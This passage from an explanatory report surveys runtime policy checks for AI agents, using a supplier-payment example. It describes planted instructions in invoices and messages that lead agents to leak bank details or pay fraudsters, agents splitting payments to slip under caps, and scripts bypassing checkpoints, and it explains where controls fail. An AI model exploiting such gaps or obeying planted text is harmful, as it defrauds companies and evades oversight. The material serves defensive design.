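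By default, the toolkit runs in the same process as the agent. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) presents this as an advantage because it adds little delay and requires no separate proxy. It is a weakness under Anderson's requirements, because code running in that process may be able to interfere with the check. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's community site, describes running the policy engine in a sidecar instead, which is a separate container beside the agent's. This protects the engine better, but the agent's container still has to send it every call.

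In Microsoft's own benchmark, policy evaluation took under 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, this covers only the evaluation of rules, and users should expect 5 to 50 milliseconds for each governed interaction between agents on different machines, mostly because of identity checks and network delay. Even 50 milliseconds is short compared with the time a language model takes to respond, so speed is unlikely to be a good reason for leaving out the check.

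The same page lists the toolkit's limits. The toolkit is application-layer middleware and doesn't provide the isolation that an operating system or hardware does. Its logs record what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. The page also states that the toolkit doesn't detect planted text that corrupts an agent's reasoning, although the launch post lists a classifier as its answer to "goal hijacking". Both statements can be true if the classifier catches some of the dangerous actions that result. But a payment to a fraudulent account looks like an ordinary payment, so a company shouldn't count on the classifier for Hallam.

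### Voluntary checks and late checks

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced checks from voluntary ones. In a voluntary check, the agent has a tool for consulting the policy engine and instructions to use it before each payment, but it can skip this step and make the payment anyway. An enforced check prevents the payment from running without a verdict from the policy engine. Voluntary checks probably prevent some mistakes, but a company can't promise an auditor that the agent ran them.

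A check can prevent a payment only if it runs before the agent makes the payment. Sometimes a company can only review the logs afterwards, for example when a vendor runs the agent and offers no way to interrupt it. This review is still worthwhile, since a prompt alert may give the company time to recall the money, and repeated problems can show where a rule is missing.

Product labels can obscure this difference. Siddique describes a "soft-block" setting for agents that depart from their declared plan. The action still runs, but it lowers the agent's trust score and triggers an alert. A finance team that wants the payment stopped needs the "hard-block" setting.

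### When the check breaks or has no rules

A checkpoint needs a default for when the policy engine crashes or doesn't respond. It can fail open, which lets actions proceed unchecked, or fail closed, which stops them. Failing closed is safer for payments, but suppliers may be paid late, and staff may switch off a system that stops work too often. A company could reasonably let the agent keep searching its own mailbox during an outage while holding any action that sends money or information out.

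Microsoft's toolkit blocks an action if an error occurs while evaluating it. But if a developer installs the toolkit and forgets to load any policies, it allows every action, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". For production, Microsoft recommends strict mode, which denies anything that no rule explicitly allows. Strict mode also blocks the renamed tool, because no rule allows the new name. A company can easily test for an empty policy by proposing a forbidden action in a test environment and seeing whether the checkpoint stops it.

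### When something changes after the verdict

A correct verdict can become wrong before the action runs. Suppose the checkpoint confirms at ten that nobody has paid the Hallam invoice, then sends the payment to a manager for approval. A colleague pays the invoice by hand at noon. The manager approves at three, the checkpoint releases the payment, and Hallam receives the money twice. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and human approval makes it worse by lengthening the gap between the check and the action.

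Little research covers what happens when something changes between an agent's check and its action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, places only two papers in this category. One, *Mind the Gap* (2025), looks at agents that check something with one tool and act on it with another. Its method uses a language model to identify pairs of tools that could be vulnerable, watches for those pairs at run time and replaces each pair with a single combined tool, which closes the gap between the two calls. According to the review, this method and rewritten prompts together cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. The other paper found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, since a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

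For the Hallam payment, the payment system could check that the invoice is unpaid and send the money in one indivisible operation. The approval should also apply only to one exact account number and amount, so that a change to either requires another decision.

### Agents that can run code

Anderson thought the machines of 1972 could support a reasonably secure system for looking up records, as long as its users could not write their own programs. Similarly, if an agent can only call a few fixed tools, a checkpoint on those tools can cover nearly everything it does. But an agent that writes and runs code may be able to act without making a tool call that the checkpoint would recognise. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat enforcement as an assumption about the agent's environment, and they list complete enforcement for agents that run code as an open problem.

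The accounts-payable agent writes scripts to read PDFs, so its checkpoint works only if isolation keeps those scripts from bypassing it. *Stop Means Stop* demonstrates one way to do this on Linux. The operating system refuses every network connection from the tool's process except the one to the gate, which controls what is released. In the paper's tests, attempts to reach other addresses failed while the connection to the gate worked. This covers only network traffic, so the company would still need the sandbox to keep scripts away from other files and stored passwords.

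Such isolation is more mature on some systems than on others. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an early preview of several ways to contain agents on Windows, including process isolation. The same month, InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft warned in its documentation against treating the new profiles as security boundaries yet, and that filtering of outbound network traffic did not work. A company using the preview then would have needed another way to stop a script from bypassing the checkpoint and sending out Hallam's bank details.

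## Permissions and coded rules for single actions

A checkpoint that holds the $5,000 Hallam payment can use the credential sent with the request, which establishes who is asking and what they may do. It can also use a coded rule to test details of the request, such as the amount and the account number.

### Whose authority a tool call carries

The company can let the accounts-payable agent use the employee's login or give the agent its own. Using the employee's login is quicker to set up, and many organisations do it, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns against it. The agent gets every right the employee has, which may include access to payroll. The payment system's log also records the employee as the payer, so if a payment turns out to be fraudulent, nobody can tell from the log whether the employee or the agent made it.

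If the agent has its own identity, the log shows clearly which actions the agent took, and the company can limit what the agent is allowed to do. But the agent works for many people and needs enough rights to serve all of them. Suppose an intern who isn't allowed to see suppliers' bank details asks the agent for Hallam's account number. The agent is allowed to read that record, and the supplier database receives only the agent's credential, so it returns the number.

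This is the confused deputy problem, which the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing file. Users could choose the file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy's remedy was for users to give the compiler their own permission to write the output file, so that it would use its own rights only for its statistics.

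Delegation applies a similar idea to agents. The credential identifies both the agent and the person it is working for, and the receiving system allows only what both are permitted to do. A supplier database that checked both sets of permissions would refuse the intern. The six cyber agencies want each agent to have its own identity, and NIST would also tie that identity to the user or system that operates the agent. Organisations can already do much of this with OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving a program limited access on someone's behalf.

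However, delegation doesn't stop the planted line in Hallam's PDF from working, because the employee and the agent are both allowed to read Hallam's bank details and send email.

The agencies also advise letting credentials expire when a task ends, which limits the damage if one leaks. NIST notes that anyone who has a static API key can use it, that such keys usually give access to a whole service, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can make a token much more specific than "may submit payments". The company could issue a token that is valid for ten minutes and allows a single payment of up to $5,000 to Hallam.

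Standards for applying all this to agents are at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents inside organisations, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Their paper consists largely of questions, including how to give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment, and how to determine whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources, the difficulty in Joseph's case of the 200 customer records.

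The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but the project is still collecting comments, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

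### What a valid credential leaves open

Even if the company gets all of this right and issues the ten-minute token for Hallam, the agent can still use it to pay the account in the newer PDF, which may belong to a fraudster, or to pay an invoice that a colleague paid yesterday. If the company wrote the account number into the token, someone would have to choose the account before the agent had read the emails, and working out which account was correct was part of the agent's job.

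Anthropic's "cancel my job" incident is similar. If users can't delete each other's jobs, checking the user's rights would stop the agent from deleting a colleague's job. But it would not stop the agent from deleting the wrong job when the user has two running under similar names.

Booth and colleagues list "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" as an open question. An agent could attach a statement of purpose to each call, which would help an investigator later. But the statement is weak evidence of what the user wanted, because the model that wrote it may have misread the request.

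### The $1,000 rule in code

A coded rule tests the details of a particular call. Engineers usually write such rules in a policy language, such as Rego, which the open-source engine Open Policy Agent uses, or Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The company's rule is that payments above $1,000 need a manager's approval. In Cedar it could look like this, with amounts in whole dollars and an added rule about unfamiliar bank accounts:

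```
// Small payments need no approval
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts-payable",
  action == Action::"submit_payment",
  resource == System::"payments"
) when { context.amount <= 1000 };

// Approved payments may be any size
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts-payable",
  action == Action::"submit_payment",
  resource == System::"payments"
) when { context.manager_approved };

// Nobody may pay an account that is not on file
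forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"submit_payment",
  resource
) when { !context.account_on_file };
```

Each rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope and usually a condition, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains. The scope covers who is asking (the principal), what they want to do (the action) and what they want to do it to (the resource). The word "context" refers to facts about the call that the checkpoint supplies. Here is what happens to three calls:

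| Proposed payment | Manager's approval | Account on file | Rules that match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | No | Yes | Permit for small payments | Allow |
| $5,000 | No | Yes | None | Deny |
| $5,000 | Yes | No | Permit for approved payments, and the ban on unknown accounts | Deny |

Cedar denies the unapproved $5,000 payment because no rule permits it, even though no rule forbids it. This behavior, called default deny, protects the company against actions that the rule's author never thought about.

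Rules can conflict, as they do for the approved payment to an unknown account. In Cedar, a matching forbid always overrides a permit, whatever order the rules come in, so the result is predictable but can be inconvenient. A manager who has phoned Hallam and confirmed the new account still can't release the payment by approving it. Either someone has to update the supplier record first, or the policy's author has to write an exception into the forbid rule. Updating the record is probably the right procedure here.

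Turning one sentence into code also forces decisions that the sentence left open. A payment of exactly $1,000 needs no approval under this version, so five transfers of $1,000 would still all pass. A payment of 900 British pounds also needs no approval, though it is worth more than $1,000, because the rule ignores currency. The code relies on another system to determine who counts as a manager and whether people may approve their own expenses, as the junior analyst did in the HANDBOOK.md test.

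Missing facts can cause a subtler error, because Cedar skips any rule that it can't evaluate. If the checkpoint fails to supply `manager_approved`, Cedar skips the permit for approved payments and denies the $5,000 payment, which is safe. If the checkpoint fails to supply `account_on_file`, Cedar skips the ban instead and allows an approved payment to a fraudster's account. The company should therefore list both facts as required in the schema, a file that describes what every request must contain, and reject any request that lacks them.

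### Amazon's policy feature for agents

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents, has a policy feature based on Cedar. The feature was fully released on 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its policy engine attaches to a gateway between agents and tools and evaluates each request before the tool receives it. Security and compliance staff can edit the rules without changing the agent's code.

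The main example in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* allows an agent to issue refunds of less than $500. The Cedar version names the tool and the gateway, reads the agent's username from the request's token, and tests `context.input.amount < 500`. If the agent tries to refund $750, no permit matches and the gateway blocks the call.

Conditions in AgentCore can use the arguments of the tool call and the contents of the caller's token. A rule can safely take the refund amount from the arguments, because the refund system receives the same number. But one of AWS's sample conditions requires an approval status of "approved-by-manager". If that status is an argument of the tool, the model fills it in, and the rule can't confirm that a manager approved the refund. A company would do better to put the approval in a token that the agent can't alter, or to leave this check to the payment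 system.

An engine with no policies denies everything, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. This default is safer than the one in Microsoft's toolkit, and staff will notice the missing policies within minutes because the agent stops working.

The guide also covers rules that depend on the time of day and rules that use a score from a guardrail, such as one for how likely a text is to be a prompt attack. A rule can apply a fixed threshold to the score, but a mistake in the score can make its decision wrong. Policy authors now write these policies in Dogwood, which accepts every valid Cedar rule and adds conditions about what the agent did earlier. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS made the language open source in August.

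### AgentSpec: rules that can ask a person

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", but the company would rather send the Hallam payment request to a manager than have it fail. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language with a wider choice of responses.

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a transfer the agent is about to make, a change in its surroundings, or the end of the task. The check is a list of conditions. If they all hold, the software enforces the rule by stopping the task, asking the user, running a different action that the rule's author specified, or having the model reconsider.

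In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may also have a colleague called Bob. The rule triggers on any transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so asks the user to confirm. The company could write a similar rule that refers any payment above $1,000 to a manager. Asking the model to reconsider would be a poor choice for payments, because it returns the decision to the model whose judgement was in doubt.

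Wang and colleagues tested the language on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files or installing untrusted software. They wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks and report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe code. In their detailed counts, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without the two categories in which the agent ran code but left out the flaw it had been asked to include. In the category of side-channel weaknesses, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

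The authors then inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. At that rate, about one in six interruptions would be a false alarm. This is tolerable if the system asks the user a question, but less so if it stops the task.

A second test used household tasks for a robot, and this one also measured how the rules affected safe tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out 15% to 79% of the dangerous instructions in nine of the ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth. With rules, it carried out none in any category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one completed task in 13. One rule, which allows the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, prevented 96 of the dangerous cases by itself, though it would presumably also block safe actions such as watering a plant that isn't on the list.

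Checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, while a whole task took 10 to 25 seconds. Both tests show that people can write effective rules for dangers that have already been described, but they provide much less evidence about dangers that nobody has described.

### Progent: permissions that change with the task

The requests "Pay the Hallam invoice" and "list our unpaid invoices" need different permissions. If an agent could submit payments only during the payment task, an instruction planted in an invoice couldn't make it send money while it was compiling the list. But writing separate rules by hand for every request would take far too long.

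*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For example, the agent may send Slack messages, but only to the user "alice". The model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary code compares each tool call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.

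This creates a risk, since an attacker's text could persuade the model to propose a dangerous permission. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions by exact methods, to check whether each proposed change would allow any call that the old policy blocked. Changes that allow no new calls take effect automatically, and the rest need explicit approval. The company can have a person decide, refuse all such changes, or approve them all, though the last option would give up the protection.

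In the paper's running example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes allowing three more tools, which requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to that name, and this change takes effect immediately. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. Even if the model follows it and proposes allowing the agent to send email, the solver identifies this as a new permission and the approver can refuse it.

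Shi and colleagues ran Progent on two sets of tests in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The researchers report that agents remained about as useful as before. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

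A finance department might see a higher figure than 6%. In the Hallam task, nobody knows which account to pay until the agent has read the mailbox, so a policy that names the account has to expand partway through. The person asked to approve that change still has to decide whether the new account is genuine, which was the original problem. Progent's guarantee also depends on the first policy. Permissions can't expand without approval, but if the model's first policy allows payments to anyone, the solver won't flag it.

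*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes two criticisms of Progent. First, the updates depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The paper discusses a design that used two separate prompts for this, and the solver check answers much of the objection as long as someone reviews the new permissions. Second, Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not prevent attacks on the agent's written answers. If a planted line led the agent to tell the employee, "Hallam has confirmed its new account," no rule would apply because the agent would not have made a tool call.

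### AgenticRei: duties and exceptions

Company policies often require something to happen after a permitted action. A company might allow the agent to pay a new supplier on condition that it notifies the finance director. Cedar and Rego have no built-in way to express such a duty. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, present a prototype called AgenticRei that does. ("Deontic" means concerned with duty and permission.)

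AgenticRei represents every action as a subject, an action and a resource. The Hallam payment would become roughly "accounts-payable agent, execute payment, high-value transaction". A logic engine outside the model checks this against a set of permissions and prohibitions and denies anything that no rule permits. A permission can carry an obligation, which a separate rule called a dispensation can waive in certain cases.

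The paper's payment example uses all of these. The agent may not make high-value payments on its own. A credential from the company's treasury overrides the prohibition, and the approved payment then carries a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days. The duty lapses if the recipient is legally exempt.

Policy writers using AgenticRei can also specify which of two conflicting rules takes priority, whereas in Cedar a ban always wins. Joshi and colleagues say simpler engines cannot express this kind of policy. That claim is more convincing for obligations than for exceptions, where it seems too strong. Adding "unless the treasury has approved" to a Cedar ban would produce the same verdict. AgenticRei's advantage is that the priority is a separate, named item, so an auditor can see who can override what.

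AgenticRei can also reason about categories, so a ban on reading health information covers genetic test results once someone records that they are a kind of health information. The company could use this to protect "supplier bank details" without listing every type of account number. But something still has to label the data, and an account number in the body of an email has no label.

The engine always issues an obligation when the rule calls for one, but it can't make the agent fulfil it. The software adds the text of the obligation to the tool's result, sets a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes. For a report due in 15 days, a company does much the same with its staff. An obligation that has to be fulfilled before any harm occurs should be a condition of the permission instead.

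This is an early prototype. It simulates the credential check by comparing the issuer's name with a list of trusted issuers instead of verifying a cryptographic signature, so it couldn't yet detect a forged treasury approval. Joshi and colleagues measured only speed, and each decision took under 10 milliseconds. They did not run agents on a set of tasks, so nobody knows how many attacks the system would stop or how much useful work it would block.

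### Rules drafted by a language model

Most companies keep their policies in documents, and few of the people who understand those documents can write Cedar. AgentCore lets staff describe a rule in English and uses a language model to write the code. If a reviewer can spot the model's mistakes, they matter less here than when the model acts directly, because the reviewer can check the rule once, before it applies to thousands of calls.

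Wang and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, could write such rules. They gave it descriptions of the agent and its tools, three sample rules, and a tenth of the dangerous cases, then tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. For self-driving cars, where the model had no dangerous cases to learn from, its rules prevented 5 of 8 traffic violations, while handwritten rules prevented all 8.

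The robot results are hard to interpret because the paper describes its 95.56% figure in two ways. In one place, it is the share of dangerous cases that the rules blocked. Elsewhere, it is precision, the share of blocked actions that were dangerous. The paper also reports recall, which is by definition the share of dangerous cases blocked, as 70.96%, so the two figures can't both measure that share. The drafted rules may have missed about 4% of dangerous actions or about 29%. Newer models would probably do better, but these figures can't show by how much.

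Some of the model's incorrect rules were too narrow. When it had to protect critical configuration files, it sometimes listed only the files in its examples and left similar ones exposed. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, including pouring water on houseplants. A finance department could get either error from the policy "don't share bank details outside the company". The model might protect only the field called "account number", or it might block all email to suppliers.

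A company can catch many such errors before a rule takes effect. AWS checks each drafted rule against the tool's schema, which should catch a condition on a field that doesn't exist. It also uses automated reasoning, which can prove, for example, that no request could satisfy a rule.

Test calls with known answers are simpler and probably more useful. In its sample code, AWS sends a $750 refund to the gateway and expects a denial. For the approval rule, the company should test payments of $1,000 and $1,001, a missing approval, and an approval from the person who asked for the payment. It should also test ordinary calls that ought to succeed, because a policy can block them by mistake. As printed, AgenticRei's example policy permits payments with treasury approval and denies whatever it doesn't permit. A $50 test payment would reveal that the policy has no permission for small payments and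 so, on its own, blocks them too, presumably by mistake.

The company can then test the rule on real traffic before enforcing it. AgentCore can log what a policy would have decided while letting every call through. A week of logs might show that the ban on unknown accounts would have stopped forty legitimate payments to new suppliers. To find dangerous actions that the rule missed, someone has to look through the calls it would have allowed.

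These tests compare the code with someone's understanding of the policy. If the people who wrote the rule and the tests both take "payments above $1,000" to mean single transfers, every test will pass and the agent will still be able to split the Hallam payment. The person who wrote the policy should therefore review the test cases, which are much easier to read than the code.

### "Reasonable" and "what the user meant"

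AWS's guide to writing rules in English lists "Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable" as a mistake and suggests "less than $10,000" instead. This is good advice for writing code, but it changes the policy. The new rule allows a $9,000 payment for a $90 delivery and blocks an $11,000 payment for new machinery that may be reasonable. A company could also check the payment against the purchase order and the supplier's past invoices. Each check would bring the rule closer to what a sensible clerk would do, but wouldn't cover the next unusual case.

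Legal terms can present the same difficulty. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* points out that whether an agent counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act depends on its intended purpose and setting, which people have to judge. Once they have decided, a rule can apply their decision to every call.

It is even harder for a rule to check what the user meant, because the relevant fact often isn't in any system the rule can query. If the two Hallam emails contain separate bills, both bills may be unpaid, approved by a manager, and payable to an account on file. The rules would then allow either payment, and only the employee knows which bill "the Hallam invoice" referred to.

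A rule can sometimes detect that an instruction is ambiguous. The company could hold any payment when the supplier has more than one open invoice and the employee hasn't given an invoice number, and have the agent ask which one to pay. This would work well for Hallam, but someone has to foresee that particular ambiguity, and the rule would not have helped in Anthropic's "clean up old branches" case.

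## Rules that depend on earlier actions or on other agents

Joseph's split payment passes a cap on single transfers, but a policy engine that remembers earlier actions can catch it.

The same action can be harmless at first and a violation later. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that checks only the command has to allow both or block both.

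*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls it a compositional authorization failure when every step passes its own check but the run as a whole breaks a policy. The email that leaks Hallam's bank details is an example.

### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms faced this problem with people long before they used agents. A market analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not then advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turns that practice into a rule that software can apply. It sorts files by company and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. An analyst may open a file if she has already opened files from the same company or has opened nothing in that company's class.

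Their example has one bank and two oil companies. A new analyst may open any file first. Once she opens a file on one oil company, she can no longer open files on the other, but she can still open the bank's.

A fixed list of permissions can't let analysts choose freely at first and then restrict them based on that choice, so the system has to record who has opened what. Brewer and Nash give the example of an analyst who falls ill and whose files management wants a colleague to take over. Whether the colleague may do so depends on what she has already opened, and her permissions don't record that.

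The system also has to keep a single record of each person's actions across programs. Otherwise, an analyst could open A's files in one program and B's in another. An employee who runs two agents could get around the wall in the same way if the policy engine tracked each agent separately.

Information can also cross the wall indirectly. Suppose one analyst copies facts about Oil Company A into the bank's files, and a second analyst, who works on the bank and Oil Company B, reads them there. Neither analyst has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash prevent this by letting people write to a company's files only if they can't read any other company's confidential information. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) considered this very restrictive and proposed building further walls as information moves. The original rule would be unworkable for an accounts-payable agent, because if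 it could read two suppliers' records, it could update neither.

### A score for each proposed action

Kaptein and colleagues extend the idea to any rule about an agent's history. Before each action, the policy engine evaluates every policy as a function with four inputs:

score = π(agent, path, proposed action, shared state)

The paper defines the score as the probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would violate that policy. The same inputs always produce the same score.

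Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't, whatever happened earlier. The Cedar rules for the Hallam payment also use the amount and the account, but not the path. An information barrier, the agents' version of the Chinese Wall, needs all four inputs. It returns 1 if the shared state records that the agent has seen data from one side and the proposed action involves the other side.

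The engine then combines the scores of all the policies:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Suppose the agent wants to email someone about the Hallam invoice. The email has a 0.5 chance of breaking a policy on confidential data and a 0.2 chance of breaking one on unfamiliar addresses. The chance of breaking neither is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so v, the chance of breaking at least one, is 0.6. Depending on thresholds the company chooses, the engine allows the email, pauses the task to give the agent a hint or ask a person, or blocks the email and ends the task.

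The company sets these thresholds for all its agents together. It aims to maximize the tasks' expected total value to the company while keeping the expected sum of their final scores within a risk budget, B. An engine that blocked everything would stay within any budget but get no work done. Kaptein and colleagues explain that B = 0.1 means tolerating an expected 0.1 policy-violating tasks completing at any moment.

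On a long task, rereading the whole path before every action would be slow. The engine instead keeps a few values for each task and updates them after every step, such as the highest sensitivity level of any data read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. Kaptein and colleagues point out that, for every policy in their paper, this leads to the same decisions as rereading the whole path.

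That is true only because they chose the values to fit the policies. A yes-or-no entry for approval doesn't record what the manager approved, so her approval of a harmless email early in the task could allow a harmful one later. And if the company adds a rule next month that depends on which suppliers' records the agent has read, the engine won't have kept that fact for tasks already under way. The company should save the full path even if the engine rarely reads it.

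*SARC* (2026), a framework for deciding where checks belong in an agent's software, describes the two approaches as largely complementary, since such a function could run at its enforcement points.

### Problems with the scores

The formula for v multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the policies' violations are independent. In the email example they probably aren't, because a message that leaks confidential data is more likely to go to an unfamiliar address. The formula gives a 0.6 probability of a violation, but the true probability would be 0.5 if every email that broke the second policy also broke the first, and 0.7 if no email broke both.

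The error grows with the number of policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, although the true figure could be as low as 0.05 if they all respond to the same risk. Kaptein and colleagues write that the score doesn't grow artificially with the number of policies, but they concede in their list of open problems that many low scores could together block an action that no single policy would block.

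Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the independence assumption in a related setting, where one agent hands work to another. Across 18,000 test missions, two agents built on the same model failed together in 90.0% of the missions in which at least one failed. If two such agents each failed on 10% of missions, both would fail on about 9.5% of missions, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly. When violations tend to occur together, multiplying probabilities as if they were independent makes v too high, so the engine is too cautious. The same calculation makes a backup agent look far more useful than it is, because it underestimates how often both agents fail.

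Second, the scores may not be probabilities. In the paper's policy against data leaks, the score for any external message is the highest sensitivity level the agent has read, divided by the top of the scale. If Hallam's bank details are level 3 out of 5, every external email for the rest of the task scores 0.6, including one that says only "Your payment is on its way." A single task that ended on such an email would use six times a budget of 0.1, yet nobody has established that 60% of such emails leak anything. If the company extended its scale to 10 and kept the old labels, the score would fall to 0.3 with no change in the risk.

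Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem. Two of them work at Kyvvu, which sells a policy engine based on these ideas. They acknowledge that the engine's scores indicate severity and that nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violation rates.

The budget is also flawed because it counts only the score at the last step of each task. If the agent emails a confidential file at step 6 with a score of 0.6, just below the company's threshold, and finishes by saving a note in an internal folder, the email doesn't count toward the budget. The leak policy returns 0 for anything that isn't an external message, so the task's final score is 0. Read literally, the formula also counts violations that were prevented. If the engine blocks an action that scores 1.0, the task ends there and the full score counts toward the budget. Counting the highest score among the actions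 that actually ran in each task would fix both problems.

Rules that return only 0 or 1 avoid the problems with independence and calibration, though the budget would still need correcting. If any such rule returns 1, v is 1, and otherwise v is 0, whether or not the rules are independent. Kaptein and colleagues expect most company policies to be of this kind. A company can therefore let its rules depend on the path and the shared state, which is the most useful part of the framework, and leave the probabilities until someone has the data to calibrate them.

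### Experiments with path-dependent rules

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, so the evidence has to come from other work. Two of the earlier systems they cite provide only a little.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at the bank Barclays that tracks each agent's events with small state machines. In its example, a bank transfer puts the machine into a "pending approval" state, and a manager has 60 seconds to approve. If no approval arrives, the system can raise a violation. This protects the money only if the transfer waits during those 60 seconds.

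The team tested MI9 on more than 1,000 synthetic scenarios, using agent records written by a language model, and reports a high detection rate with few false alarms. It also claims that events that arrive late can cause missed violations but never false alarms. Its own example seems to contradict this, because if the manager approves in time but the message arrives late, the machine will falsely record a missing approval.

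The original Agent Behavioral Contracts paper, also from 2026, describes software that attaches a set of rules to each agent and enforces them while the agent runs. As Bhardwaj and colleagues restate the design, the software evaluates each turn without considering earlier turns. It could catch a split payment only if another component kept the total and included it in the description of the current turn.

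Pandey and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave an agent built on the model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Each disclosure passed its own check, but in 22 of 60 runs the disclosures together exceeded what the user had agreed to. A guard that compared each action with the task's declared purpose made no measurable difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures eliminated the violations and blocked nothing in 120 control runs where the agent did nothing wrong. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

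This is one small, artificial task, and the researchers had specified the limit in advance. The result is still good evidence that giving a check memory of earlier actions can work where judging each action more strictly does not.

Sistla and colleagues tested their system, Tether, on more realistic work. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and observes which files and addresses it touches. It marks files as public or sensitive and keeps the mark on data as it moves, so it allows the first upload of the status report and blocks the second. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real file system.

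The researchers tested Tether on two collections of coding-agent runs, with 344 harmful and 1,590 harmless runs in all. Tether blocked every harmful run within its scope, but it also wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. Some of these false alarms happen because, when a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether as a precaution treats the second file as containing data from the first. If a script read the Hallam invoice and wrote out a list of payment dates, Tether would treat the list as sensitive even if it contained no bank details.

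Tether's perfect score holds only within its scope. It cannot follow data through databases or background services that it doesn't trace, though it can block access to them. It also isn't designed to catch attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges, such as a payment to the wrong Hallam account.

### A running total for the Hallam invoice

If the agent splits the Hallam payment into five transfers of $1,000, a $1,000 limit on the unapproved total for each invoice lets the first through and stops the other four. If the account belongs to a fraudster, the limit reduces the loss from $5,000 to $1,000, but the company may never recover that $1,000.

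In this case, a better rule is to require approval for any payment towards an invoice of more than $1,000. This rule needs no memory, because the finance system already contains the full amount of the invoice, and it would stop the first transfer too. A running total is most useful when nobody knows the final amount in advance, as with the 200 customer lookups, or when someone has divided the bill before the agent sees it.

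The company also has to decide what to count. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works through a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The engine keeps a separate total for every recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if the total so far plus the new amount is within the cap. A trusted clock assigns the day, so the agent can't choose a convenient date. But an agent could still pay up to the cap just before midnight and again just after it. Other choices leave other gaps:

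| Total kept for | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each invoice | Several transfers towards one $5,000 invoice | The same bill sent as five invoices for $1,000 |
| Each supplier and day | Five small Hallam invoices in one afternoon | A payment of $1,000 every day for a week |
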